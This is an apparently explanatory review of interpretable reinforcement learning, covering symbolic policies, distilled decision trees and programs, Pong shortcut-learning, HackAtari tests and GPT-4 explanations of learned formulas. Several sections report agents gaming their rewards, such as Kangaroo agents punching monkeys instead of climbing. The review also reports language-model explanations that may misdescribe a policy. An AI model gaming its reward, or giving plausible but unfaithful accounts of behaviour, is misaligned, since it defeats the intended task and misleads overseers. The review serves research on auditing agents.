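# Symbolic structure and language models for explaining and checking what an agent does

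## How agents turn observations into actions, and what an explanation of them must do

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, one after another. Examples include programs that play video games, book flights or edit code. An agent's *policy* is the function that maps its observations to actions. Most modern policies are neural networks made of thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why an agent acted as it did just by reading those numbers.

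Researchers have tried two remedies that rely on words and symbols. One is to write the policy, or its top layer, as rules over named things, often with help from a language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text). The other is to leave the policy unchanged and ask a language model what the agent's actions caused, or whether the agent is allowed to take them. How much either remedy achieves depends on what we mean by understanding or checking an agent. A very small game can make those meanings precise.

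### A key and a door

In DoorKey, a common test game, a player in a walled grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door of the same colour and walk to a green square. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the player five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, open. A *state* is a description of the whole situation at one moment, including where the player stands and whether the door is locked. The player gets only part of it, an *observation*, which here covers the 7 × 7 patch of cells in front of it. After each action the game returns a number, the *reward*. It is zero until the player reaches the green square, and then it is

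1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed).

With 100 steps allowed, a player that arrives after 20 earns 0.82, and one that arrives on the last step earns 0.1. In *reinforcement learning* the agent improves its policy by trial and error, looking for the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward does not depend on using keys or doors, so a player that found another way to the green square in the same number of steps would score just as well.

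Suppose the player gets the game as a picture. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual policy as a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each action. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each is 12,288 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these through several layers to produce five probabilities, perhaps 0.91 for "pick up" and very little for the rest. The player then picks up the key, and the only complete explanation of that choice is the whole calculation.

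The alternative begins by turning the picture into an *object-centric state*, a list of objects with properties such as type, position and colour: a yellow key one cell ahead, a locked yellow door, a player with empty hands. Over such a list one can define *predicates*, named conditions on objects that are true, false or true to a degree, such as locked(door) or samecolor(key, door). The policy can then consist of rules. An agent in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned these two, here in plain words:

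- Pick up X if X is a key, its colour matches the door's, and the player carries nothing.
- Open X if X is a locked door and the player carries a key of the same colour.

This is a *symbolic policy*, meaning a policy written as rules, a decision tree, a formula or a program over named quantities. The reason for the agent's action now fits on one line.

A predicate's *grounding* is the link between its name and the observations that make it true. The rules do not supply this link, and Veronese and colleagues assume that the designer has it in advance. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) works out more of the grounding for GetOut, a similar game with a moving enemy. The game supplies the list of objects, and a small function turns the distance between two objects into a degree of truth for "closeby",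 say 0.3. The learned rules, such as jumping when an enemy is close by, operate on those degrees. "Closeby" therefore means whatever the function computes, which may differ from what a reader takes the word to mean.

### What the structure adds

Many policies can earn the same reward in training. If the key was always on the left, "go left" worked as well as "go to the key". A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever in its design makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that ordinary networks have such biases too. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small calculation at every position in the picture, so it favours solutions that depend mainly on how neighbouring pixels combine, and little on where they are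 in the picture.

A rule learner that is given a list of objects has to state its solutions in terms of those objects, so its rules apply to a key wherever the key lies. The rules can also mention relations between objects, so the single condition "same colour as the door" covers yellow, red and blue without the learner having to learn each colour separately. Such learners usually keep their rules short, so a decision depends on three or four conditions instead of thousands of pixels.

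These preferences can improve an agent's performance. Veronese and colleagues took rules that an agent had learned on a 5 × 5 grid with one key and used them to guide a neural agent training on larger grids. On 8 × 8 grids with two or four keys, its average return was more than double that of the same kind of network without rules. With one key, the rules made little difference. Performance fell when the researchers set the confidence in the rules close to 1, because the rules came from an easier game. Battaglia and colleagues had already warned that a mismatched bias can constrain a learner too strongly.

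A preference for short rules does not guarantee the right rule. Symbolic learners, like networks, can rely on a *shortcut*, which is a feature that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. A rule as short as "go left" may do so. The advantage of a symbolic rule is that someone who reads it has a chance of noticing the shortcut. For example, a decision tree revealed that a Pong player was tracking the wrong object.

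### Built in, or added afterwards

An explanation can be built into an agent's policy or added later. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls the first kind intrinsic and the second *post-hoc*. Of the works it covers that aim for a readable policy, 54 learn one directly and 34 train a readable copy of an opaque policy.

*Distillation* is training a simpler model to copy the behaviour of a more complex one. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researchers run the trained network, record each state with the action the network chose, and fit a small decision tree to the record. They then run the tree, label each state it reached with the action the network would choose, and refit the tree on all the data. The second round matters because a copy's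 small mistakes lead it into states that the network never reached. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, copies that had only the first round did worse.

The type of explanation the tree provides depends on how it is used. If the tree chooses the player's actions, the explanation is built in. If the network chooses them and people are shown the tree, the explanation is post-hoc and can be wrong. The neural DoorKey player falls between these two cases. The rules influence its choices, less and less as training goes on, but the network's own estimates still contribute to every choice it makes from experience, so the two rules above are not its policy.

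An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually produced the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a system in which one model chose a game player's actions and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanations could be plausible even if they misdescribed how the first model chose its actions.

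An explanation can also look poor and still be accurate. Delfosse and colleagues computed which inputs most influenced one move of a neural GetOut player. The top scores were for the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal speed (1.21) and the enemy's vertical speed (1.10). The player's own position was not among them. They regard this as a poor explanation. It is certainly a poor account of how to play the game, but it might be a fairly accurate account of a network that relies on odd inputs, in which case the fault lies in the policy. One could test this by changing the key's speed and seeing whether the move changes.

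A faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. *Simulatability* is how well a person can work out from the explanation what the agent will do next. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A large model may still need few steps for each decision. A decision tree ten questions deep, for example, may contain 1,023 questions, but each decision uses only ten. Lipton concludes that neither trees nor rules are inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact network. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents, where rules that govern every low-level action become too numerous to read.

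*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability directly, by asking people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. Kohler and colleagues use proxies that are easier to collect. They rewrite every policy in the same plain code, then measure the seconds a computer needs for one decision and the bytes the policy occupies. They find that these proxies lead to much the same conclusions as earlier user studies. However, a policy's size in bytes does not show whether a reader understands a word such as "closeby".

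### Rudin's argument

Because separate explanations are risky, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using models that need none. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases. The problem is worse for an agent because it acts repeatedly. If the errors were independent, such an explanation would match all the moves in a 20-move game only about one time in eight.

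An explanation must also do more than match a system's outputs. Courts in the United States use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a model of the score that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can accurately predict the outputs of one that does not, without explaining how that model produces them.

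Rudin thinks people exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using readable models. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs to predict re-arrest, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate. Rudin therefore proposes, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

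The first half of Rudin's argument carries over to agents, with one qualification. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time can still help a developer who is hunting for bugs and can test each suggestion, though it is not good enough for someone who must rely on it when making a decision. The second half carries over less well because it assumes meaningful features, which an object list has and a screen of pixels lacks. With pixels, someone must solve the grounding problem before Rudin's claim about accuracy applies. Results so far are mixed. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, small distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. In some cases the more readable policy scored higher.

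### Whether anyone needs to write the symbols down

Another objection is that large networks may come to behave as if they had rules, even if nobody supplies any. The dispute goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Symbol systems have this property by default, unlike neural networks.

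Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that pretraining changes a network's inductive biases. After enough text, or after practice on many small learning problems (*meta-learning*), a network can learn a new rule from a few examples and combine familiar parts in new ways. They are writing about theories of the human mind, but the point also applies to agents, whose rule-like preferences need not come from rules in their design. They concede that the networks learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and code, that they need trillions of words where a child needs perhaps 100 million at most, and that a change of capitalisation can still alter their behaviour.

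In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained on invented languages, in which one word might stand for a coloured disc and another for "repeat three times". The network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems inside it. It was a transformer trained for one task, so its failures are little direct evidence about today's large language models. Their stronger point is that even perfectly systematic behaviour would not show why the system must go on behaving that way. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) likewise concludes that benchmark accuracy cannot settle the matter.

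So researchers have looked inside. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a three-stage mechanism in the model Llama3-70B: early parts turn words into abstract variables, middle parts continue the pattern over those variables, and late parts look up the word that belongs to the next one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with the formula

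W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ stands for an element such as a word, rᵢ for its role in the structure, ⊗ for the product that binds the two, and W and b for a final rescaling. The models behaved much as before when the formula's vectors replaced their own. The formula also allowed precise edits. When the researchers moved "clever" from one role to another inside a network that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", it responded as if the lawyer were the clever one.

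This evidence weakens the claim that an agent needs explicit symbols to learn rule-like behaviour, but it is much less help to a person who wants to read the policy. The structure that McCoy and colleagues found appears as a row of decimals, and to interpret it someone must propose a form for it and fit a second model to test the proposal. A person can read a list of two rules about keys and doors without that work, provided the symbols in the rules correctly match what the agent observes.

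### What a language model is for

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. It can do a new task from instructions and a few examples, so a user can give it a game manual, an object list or a log of moves and ask for more text.

That text may be a rule or a description of what a policy does. Emunds and colleagues have a language model write rules for when an agent switches between skills. The rules run as ordinary code, and a reader can inspect them without knowing how the model arrived at them. A description of what a policy does is a post-hoc explanation, with all the risks that Lipton described.

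Some questions about an agent's actions call for a verdict. A question of *token causation* asks whether one particular event caused another, such as whether picking up this key caused this door to open, rather than what causes what in general. A *permissibility judgement* is a verdict on whether morality or stated rules allow an action, such as taking a key that belongs to somebody else. A *guard* is a component that inspects an agent's proposed action and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person.

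In much of this research, a judge counts as reliable if it agrees with people. That standard is sensible for moral questions, where there may be no better one, though people disagree among themselves. Causal questions often have factual answers that can be tested, for example by replaying a game without the key to see whether the door still opens. A judge can agree with most people and be wrong about the cause, or disagree with them and be right.

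Someone who wants to act on the verdicts also needs error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of bad actions that a check lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good actions that it stops. If a guard with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 1,000 good actions and 10 bad ones, it stops nine of the bad actions and fifty of the good ones, so it is right about 95% of the time. A guard that allowed everything would be right 99% of the time but would miss all ten bad actions. Missing one bad action in ten may be tolerable for a character in a game, but probably not for an agent that can send a company's payments, where holding up fifty good payments would matter too.

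## A decision tree that shows what a Pong player is tracking

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, that usually beat the game's built-in opponent. When the researchers turned one agent's policy into a decision tree, they found that the agent was following the opponent's paddle and hardly using the ball.

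### From frames to an action

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named quantities through which all information must pass on its way from a model's input to its output. An image classifier with such a layer might first estimate a bird's wing colour and beak length, and then name the species from those estimates alone. SCoBots have two bottlenecks in a row:

frames → objects → relations → action

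The object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with its type, size, colour, current position and position one frame earlier. The relation extractor then applies functions that people chose in advance to compute numbers such as the distance between two objects along one axis or an object's speed. Finally, a decision tree maps those numbers to an action. At one moment in the game Skiing, for example, the tree output "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

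The relations matter more for a decision tree than for a neural network. Each node in an ordinary tree compares one number with one threshold. A tree needs only one node to tell whether the ball is higher than the paddle if it has the difference between their heights, but it needs many if it has only the two heights, because the right threshold for one depends on the other. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks with the same inputs did clearly worse in only one.

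### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning usually improves a network through many small adjustments to its weights, and a decision tree is hard to train this way. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried a method that refits a tree at every step of training. On cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

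SCoBots therefore start with a small neural network, two layers of 64 units, which learns to play from the relations. The tree then learns from the network through VIPER, a distillation method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced. As is usual in distillation, the tree plays, the network labels the states the tree reaches, and the method fits a new tree to the growing record. VIPER adds a weight for each state, based on how much reward a wrong action there could lose. Before each fit, it samples a new dataset from the record in proportion to these weights. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best.

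Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the same quantity when the network chooses the first action too. The weight of a state is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the gap between the network's choice and the worst choice available. Suppose the ball is flying away, and the three possible moves lead to expected rewards of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. The weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.6, −0.8 and −0.9, the weight is 1.5. The second state then turns up 150 times as often in the tree's training data, so the fitting procedure spends the tree's limited number of questions on moments like that one.

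Some networks, including those in SCoBots, output action probabilities rather than Q-values. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight is then large when the network gives one action a much higher probability than another. This measures the network's confidence, which may not match how much the choice of action affects future reward.

In their Pong experiment, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes averaged 20 points out of a possible 21, and a perfect score required 769 nodes. Without the weights, the trees needed 3,459 and 7,967 nodes to reach the same scores. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later reported that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse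 and colleagues repeated the comparison on the standard Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights.

### What the Pong tree revealed

Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots on nine Atari games. They trained each agent three times, from different random starting points and for 20 million frames per run, and compared it with a convolutional network that saw the screen. SCoBots did about as well overall, but results varied by game. In Pong, SCoBots averaged 17.2 points, against 16.4 for the network and 14.6 for a human player. In Boxing, SCoBots with expert guidance scored 69 and the network scored 90.

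When the researchers followed one decision through the Pong tree, they were surprised to find that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball was 99.6%, so an agent that stays level with the opponent is nearly always level with the ball.

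The researchers suggest that the agent preferred the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. That would make sense for a network that takes pixels as input, but it is less clear why flicker would affect SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory.

To test the finding, they ran the trained agents on modified versions of Pong. In one, the opponent was invisible but still played, and both the SCoBots and the convolutional networks dropped to the scores of random play. In another version, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stood still after returning the ball, which broke the link between its height and the ball's.

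The networks' failure was striking because their *importance maps*, which show how strongly each region of the screen influences a network's output, had looked reassuring. The maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, as one might expect for a competent player. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) says that such a map misleads viewers because the network uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. The map may have been right about which regions mattered, but it cannot distinguish this shortcut from good tactics, because a player who looked at the opponent's paddle in order to aim away from it could produce the same map.

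The invisible-opponent test is weaker evidence of the shortcut than LazyEnemy. It removes something that was on the screen throughout training, so a network may fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy is fairer because it keeps every object visible and changes only the opponent's movement. For SCoBots, the tree provides further evidence because it contains the comparison between the paddles. For the convolutional networks, the shortcut is only inferred from how they failed.

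Once the researchers knew the problem, they fixed it simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Agents that earned extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height also did not come to depend on the opponent. The extra reward sped up early learning too, because agents new to the game hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

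However, removing an object is a crude fix because it can also remove useful information. A good human player looks at the opponent to see where the gap is. The repaired agent cannot do this, and wins with steep shots that the built-in opponent tends to miss.

### When the reward is at fault

The problem in Kangaroo was different. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys earns more points in total than climbing does, and their unguided agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched. The agents had found a way to earn reward that the game's designers did not intend, rather than mistaking one signal for another. Anyone who watched them play could have seen this without a tree.

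The researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, which meant going left or right, depending on the floor, and going up. Guided agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for unguided SCoBots and 790 for the convolutional network. If those are the game's own points, as the comparison with human scores suggests, the unguided agents were not maximising even the reward they had, because they had settled on a safe source of points and never found a better one.

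Adding rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In Skiing, the player must pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of the run. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. It skied properly only after they added a reward for speed, scoring −6,530, compared with −4,336 for humans and about −23,000 without guidance.

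### How much of this was due to the tree

The structure of SCoBots exposed the Pong shortcut but did not prevent it. The rules "stay level with the ball" and "stay level with the opponent" are equally short and earn almost the same reward. An object list may even make the shortcut easier to learn, since it gives the opponent's height as a single number.

The tree also didn't show that anything was wrong. An expert had to read it, know that the ball is what matters in Pong, and investigate why the opponent's position worked so well. A causal model of the game could show why, but the tree contained no information about what moves the opponent. Whether the shortcut counts as a fault also depends on how the agent will be used. It does almost no harm if the agent only ever plays the original game.

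The tree helped by suggesting which test to run. Researchers could have hidden the opponent at any time and seen the networks fail, but networks had been playing Pong for about ten years before anyone reported this problem. That delay suggests that knowing what to test for is quite useful.

What a tree reveals also depends on its inputs. The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted in 2018 received the ball's position and speed and the movements of the player's own paddle, but nothing about the opponent. It scored a perfect 21 without being able to use the shortcut of following the opponent. The network it copied saw the whole screen and may well have used that shortcut. If so, the tree reproduced the network's choices from different information, and although it would correctly show how the tree itself played, it would give a false account of how the network played, which the perfect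 score would make easier to believe.

### Where the objects come from

SCoBots got the positions of objects from OCAtari, which reads them directly from the memory of the emulator, the program that runs the Atari games. These positions are almost perfectly accurate, and a robot with a camera has no comparable source.

To see how much this mattered, Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with 5% of the detections dropped at random and positions shifted by random errors. These errors had a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis, about a fifth of the height of a Pong paddle. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these were the neural versions of SCoBots, before distillation, so the result doesn't show that the trees are equally robust. A tree that compares a distance with an exact threshold might be less robust.

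Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a detector that learned to find objects in the frames without labels. They also replaced the decision tree with a set of if-then rules that vote on the action. In Pong, their best rule-based agent scored 14.4, close to the 15.0 that the same set-up scored with objects read from memory. But with other network sizes and inputs, the rules lost to the built-in opponent, scoring between −3 and −8. In Boxing, the best score was 51.8 with learned objects and 91.2 with objects from memory. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, and the researchers did not train an agent on that game.

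Grandien and colleagues say that errors can build up from one stage to the next. They also concede that their rules are hard to read, because there are many of them, each has many conditions, and rules that recommend different actions can apply to the same situation. Their agent doesn't need the emulator's memory, but it has lost much of the readability it was built to provide.

### Tests on modified games

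The Pong tests grew into HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. The original source code is not available, so the researchers change each game by overwriting values in memory while it runs. Many of the variations should make a game easier. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. An agent that has learned what the task is should do at least as well in this version as in the original.

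Blüml and colleagues tested about a dozen kinds of agent on such variations. They measured the change in each agent's score after subtracting what random play earns in each version. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. Agents that used object lists coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. IMPALA, the strongest convolutional agent, lost more than half its score on ten of the 15 variations that people also played.

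The people practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. This is good evidence that the variations are not harder. It is weaker evidence about how people and agents compare, because the people could learn during their 15 minutes on each variation, while the agents' policies were fixed.

More recent work suggests that how a list describes its objects can matter as much as having the list. Most object-based agents receive positions as screen coordinates. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object. A treasure five pixels to the player's right then has the same coordinates wherever the player is on the screen, so the agent has to learn how to respond only once.

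Replacing screen coordinates with relative positions raised a neural agent's typical score on 13 Atari games from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A network that saw only pixels scored 0.69. On the HackAtari variations, the agent with relative positions lost 4% of its score, while the one with screen coordinates lost 30%.

These agents were more robust, but they were neural networks and so no easier to read. Using relative positions would not remove the Pong shortcut either. If the opponent's height tracks the ball's, then it still does when both are measured relative to the player, and the original SCoBots tree used that relative distance between opponent and player. Derstroff and colleagues also took their objects from the emulator's memory.

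Finer tests should become easier to build with *JAXtari* (2026), which recreates Atari-style games in new code with objects available from the start. Researchers can edit this code directly to change one assumption of a game at a time.

### Editing a policy by hand

If people can read a policy, they may also be able to correct it without retraining it. Bastani and colleagues did this with a toy version of Pong that has one paddle and no opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in 50 trial games. The researchers wrote the tree and the game's physics as a logical formula and used the program Z3 to search for a starting position from which the paddle would miss. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth instead of going to the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree, ran the search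 again, and proved that the corrected tree never loses. They could not do the same for the real Atari game because they had no exact description of how it works.

Kohler and colleagues turned trees into short Python programs, which are easier to edit. Their trees can also test whether the difference between two quantities exceeds a threshold, so people do not have to list the useful relations in advance. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks they copied in six of eight Atari games.

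One of the Pong program's six tests used the familiar shortcut of checking the opponent's height instead of the ball's. The researchers replaced "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y". The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer failed against the lazy opponent. It needed no retraining because the two heights are almost equal in normal play, so the thresholds still worked. A shortcut would be harder to remove if no other variable could replace it so closely.

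The researchers also edited a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers but earns points more reliably by shooting enemies. They added a missing rule at the start, one line that makes the submarine go up once it has collected a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

They also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, including SCoBots. The practitioners rated the Python programs highest for being easy to understand and trust. They did not have to predict the agent's next move, so the study does not measure simulatability. It also does not show whether people who do not program would find the policies readable.

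Edits can also be converted back into a neural network. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025, *Neural DNF-MT*) designed a network whose connections translate into logical rules and back. They trained it to walk down a corridor with three doors, then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the first task failed the second. The researchers rewrote a few of their own network's rules and converted them back into weights, and the edited network finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

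Extracting rules from the network can make the agent perform worse. The method sets each connection to full strength or to zero, so a condition that used to count for little may now count as much as the rest. Of 32 training runs in the corridor, 25 produced working rules. In blackjack, the agent's win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% when the researchers extracted its rules.

One of the corridor rules makes the agent move forward under a condition that can be read as "there is a wall in the top right corner of the agent's view." The rule works because the corridor always has the same layout. Someone who reads the rule can guess, before running any test, that the agent might get stuck in a wider corridor.

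## Language models that put a learned policy into words

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* that people need to know formal logic to read a policy written as logical rules, and a programming language to read one written as a program. Their system, INSIGHT, learns a policy as a mathematical formula and then has OpenAI's language model GPT-4 explain the formula in English. INSIGHT also finds objects from the screen image instead of reading them from the emulator's memory.

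### From frames to a formula

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. INSIGHT uses two that work on images. FastSAM outlines the objects in a picture, and DeAot follows outlined objects through a video. FastSAM needs about 0.07 seconds per frame, which would add eight days to a training run of ten million frames. Luo and colleagues therefore use the two models only once per game, to label the position and size of each object in 10,000 frames recorded from a trained neural agent.

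A small convolutional network then learns to reproduce these labels from the latest four frames. It estimates whether each object is present, how large it is and where its centre is, using coordinates from 0 to 1. This is also distillation, but the small network copies the large models' perception instead of an agent's choices. INSIGHT takes 2 milliseconds to make a whole decision, while agents built on two earlier object finders take 40 and 50.

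The policy is an *equation learner*, a network whose units compute simple functions such as squares, cubes and products instead of the usual ones. If most of its weights are zero, one can multiply it out into a formula of readable length. But a short formula over coordinates explores a game poorly, because it cannot express many of the strategies worth trying. So an ordinary neural network plays during training, and the formula learns to copy it. Both learn at the same time, by minimising

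L = L_play + L_copy + λ₁L_short + λ₂L_objects.

L_play is the network's usual reinforcement-learning loss. L_copy is the average of −Σₐ p(a) log q(a), where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the network and the formula give to action a. It is smallest when the two agree. L_short penalises non-zero weights in the formula, and L_objects penalises errors in the object positions. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. After training, the researchers keep the perception network and the formula.

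They trained INSIGHT three times on each of nine Atari games and compared it with a neural agent of the same design that had no object labels. The average scores were:

| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 310 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,455 |
| SpaceInvaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 1,652 |
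| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 20,182 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 32 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| MsPacman | 3,043 | 2,737 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT has the higher average score in seven games, but there were only three runs and the neural agent's results varied widely. In Enduro, the neural agent's scores had a standard deviation of 730, more than their average. The results are better evidence that the formula performs about as well as the network than that it performs better, but that is still a good result for a readable policy. On a driving simulator, INSIGHT completed 63% of its trips after five million steps, compared with 49% for the neural agent.

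Learning from reward also changed how accurately the perception network located objects. In Pong, the average error for the objects that the formula uses fell from 3.1% of the screen to 1.3%. In Enduro it fell from 12.2% to 6.7%, but in Breakout it rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. In Freeway it was still 14.8% after training, although the agent played better than a human. A formula can work with inaccurate positions as long as they vary usefully with the scene. But a reader who takes them for the true positions of the cars will be misled, even if GPT-4 explains the formula well.

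### One formula and its explanation

INSIGHT's Pong formula computes two scores for each of the three actions (up, down and stay). One of the scores for "up" has about twenty terms, including

1.6 y_agent,3 − 8.2 y_agent,4 + 0.45 y_opponent,1 + 0.063 x_ball,4 − 0.085 y_ball,3.

Here y is an object's height measured from the top of the screen down, x is its horizontal position, and the number is the frame, with 4 the current one and 1 the oldest. If u₁ and u₂ are the two scores for "up", the probability of moving up is

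(exp u₁ + exp u₂) / (the sum of exp s over all six scores s).

The coefficient −8.2 means that if the agent's paddle were a tenth of the screen lower, this score would fall by 0.82, and its exponential would fall by more than half. Moving the ball from the top of the screen to the bottom in frame 3 would change the score by only 0.085. The formula is explicit, but few people would want to work through six scores like this one.

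GPT-4 needs to be told what y_agent,4 stands for, so the researchers begin with a step they call *concept grounding*. The prompt describes the rules of Pong, the three actions, the direction of each axis and how the variables are named, and then lists the formula. When the researchers simply asked for an explanation, GPT-4 gave empty answers about the policy being complex, so they now ask it to work out how each variable affects the scores, then how the scores affect the probabilities, and only then to summarise. They also require it to base its conclusions on the mathematics of the policy rather than on general knowledge of the game.

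The prompt for explaining a single move also includes the value of each variable and a *gradient*, which measures how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as that variable changes. In one published prompt, the agent has moved up. The gradient is −0.049 for the current height of the agent's paddle and 0.021 for the height of the opponent's paddle three steps earlier. No coordinate of the ball has a gradient larger than 0.0013. All the gradients are small, as they must be when the policy gives the chosen action a probability close to 1, so only their relative sizes are informative. They suggest that the move depended far more on the opponent than on the ball.

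Luo and colleagues conclude from GPT-4's explanation of such a move that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed behaviour. This looks like the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in their Pong tree, and the lazy-opponent test would show whether INSIGHT depends on it too. In this case the English text helped to expose a suspicious policy. But in the opening figure of *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, GPT-4 explains a move up as mainly a response to the ball's vertical position. That sample may come from another moment or another training run. If it describes a formula like the one above, it is wrong and would falsely reassure most readers, because a good player follows the ball.

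The prompt may encourage this. It requires an explanation based entirely on the equations, values and gradients, but it also suggests asking whether the move would earn the agent a point. Nothing in the formula represents earning points, so GPT-4 can answer only from its general knowledge of Pong.

The published prompt also contains a different kind of error. The agent's paddle has height 1.0 in the first three frames and 0.0 in the fourth. A Pong paddle cannot jump from the bottom of the screen to the top in one step, so the perception network must have misplaced it. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4 misdescribed the paddle's movement in one explanation, and they suspect that fluctuating coordinates were the cause. If the coordinates are wrong, GPT-4 could describe the formula and its inputs perfectly and still report a movement that did not happen.

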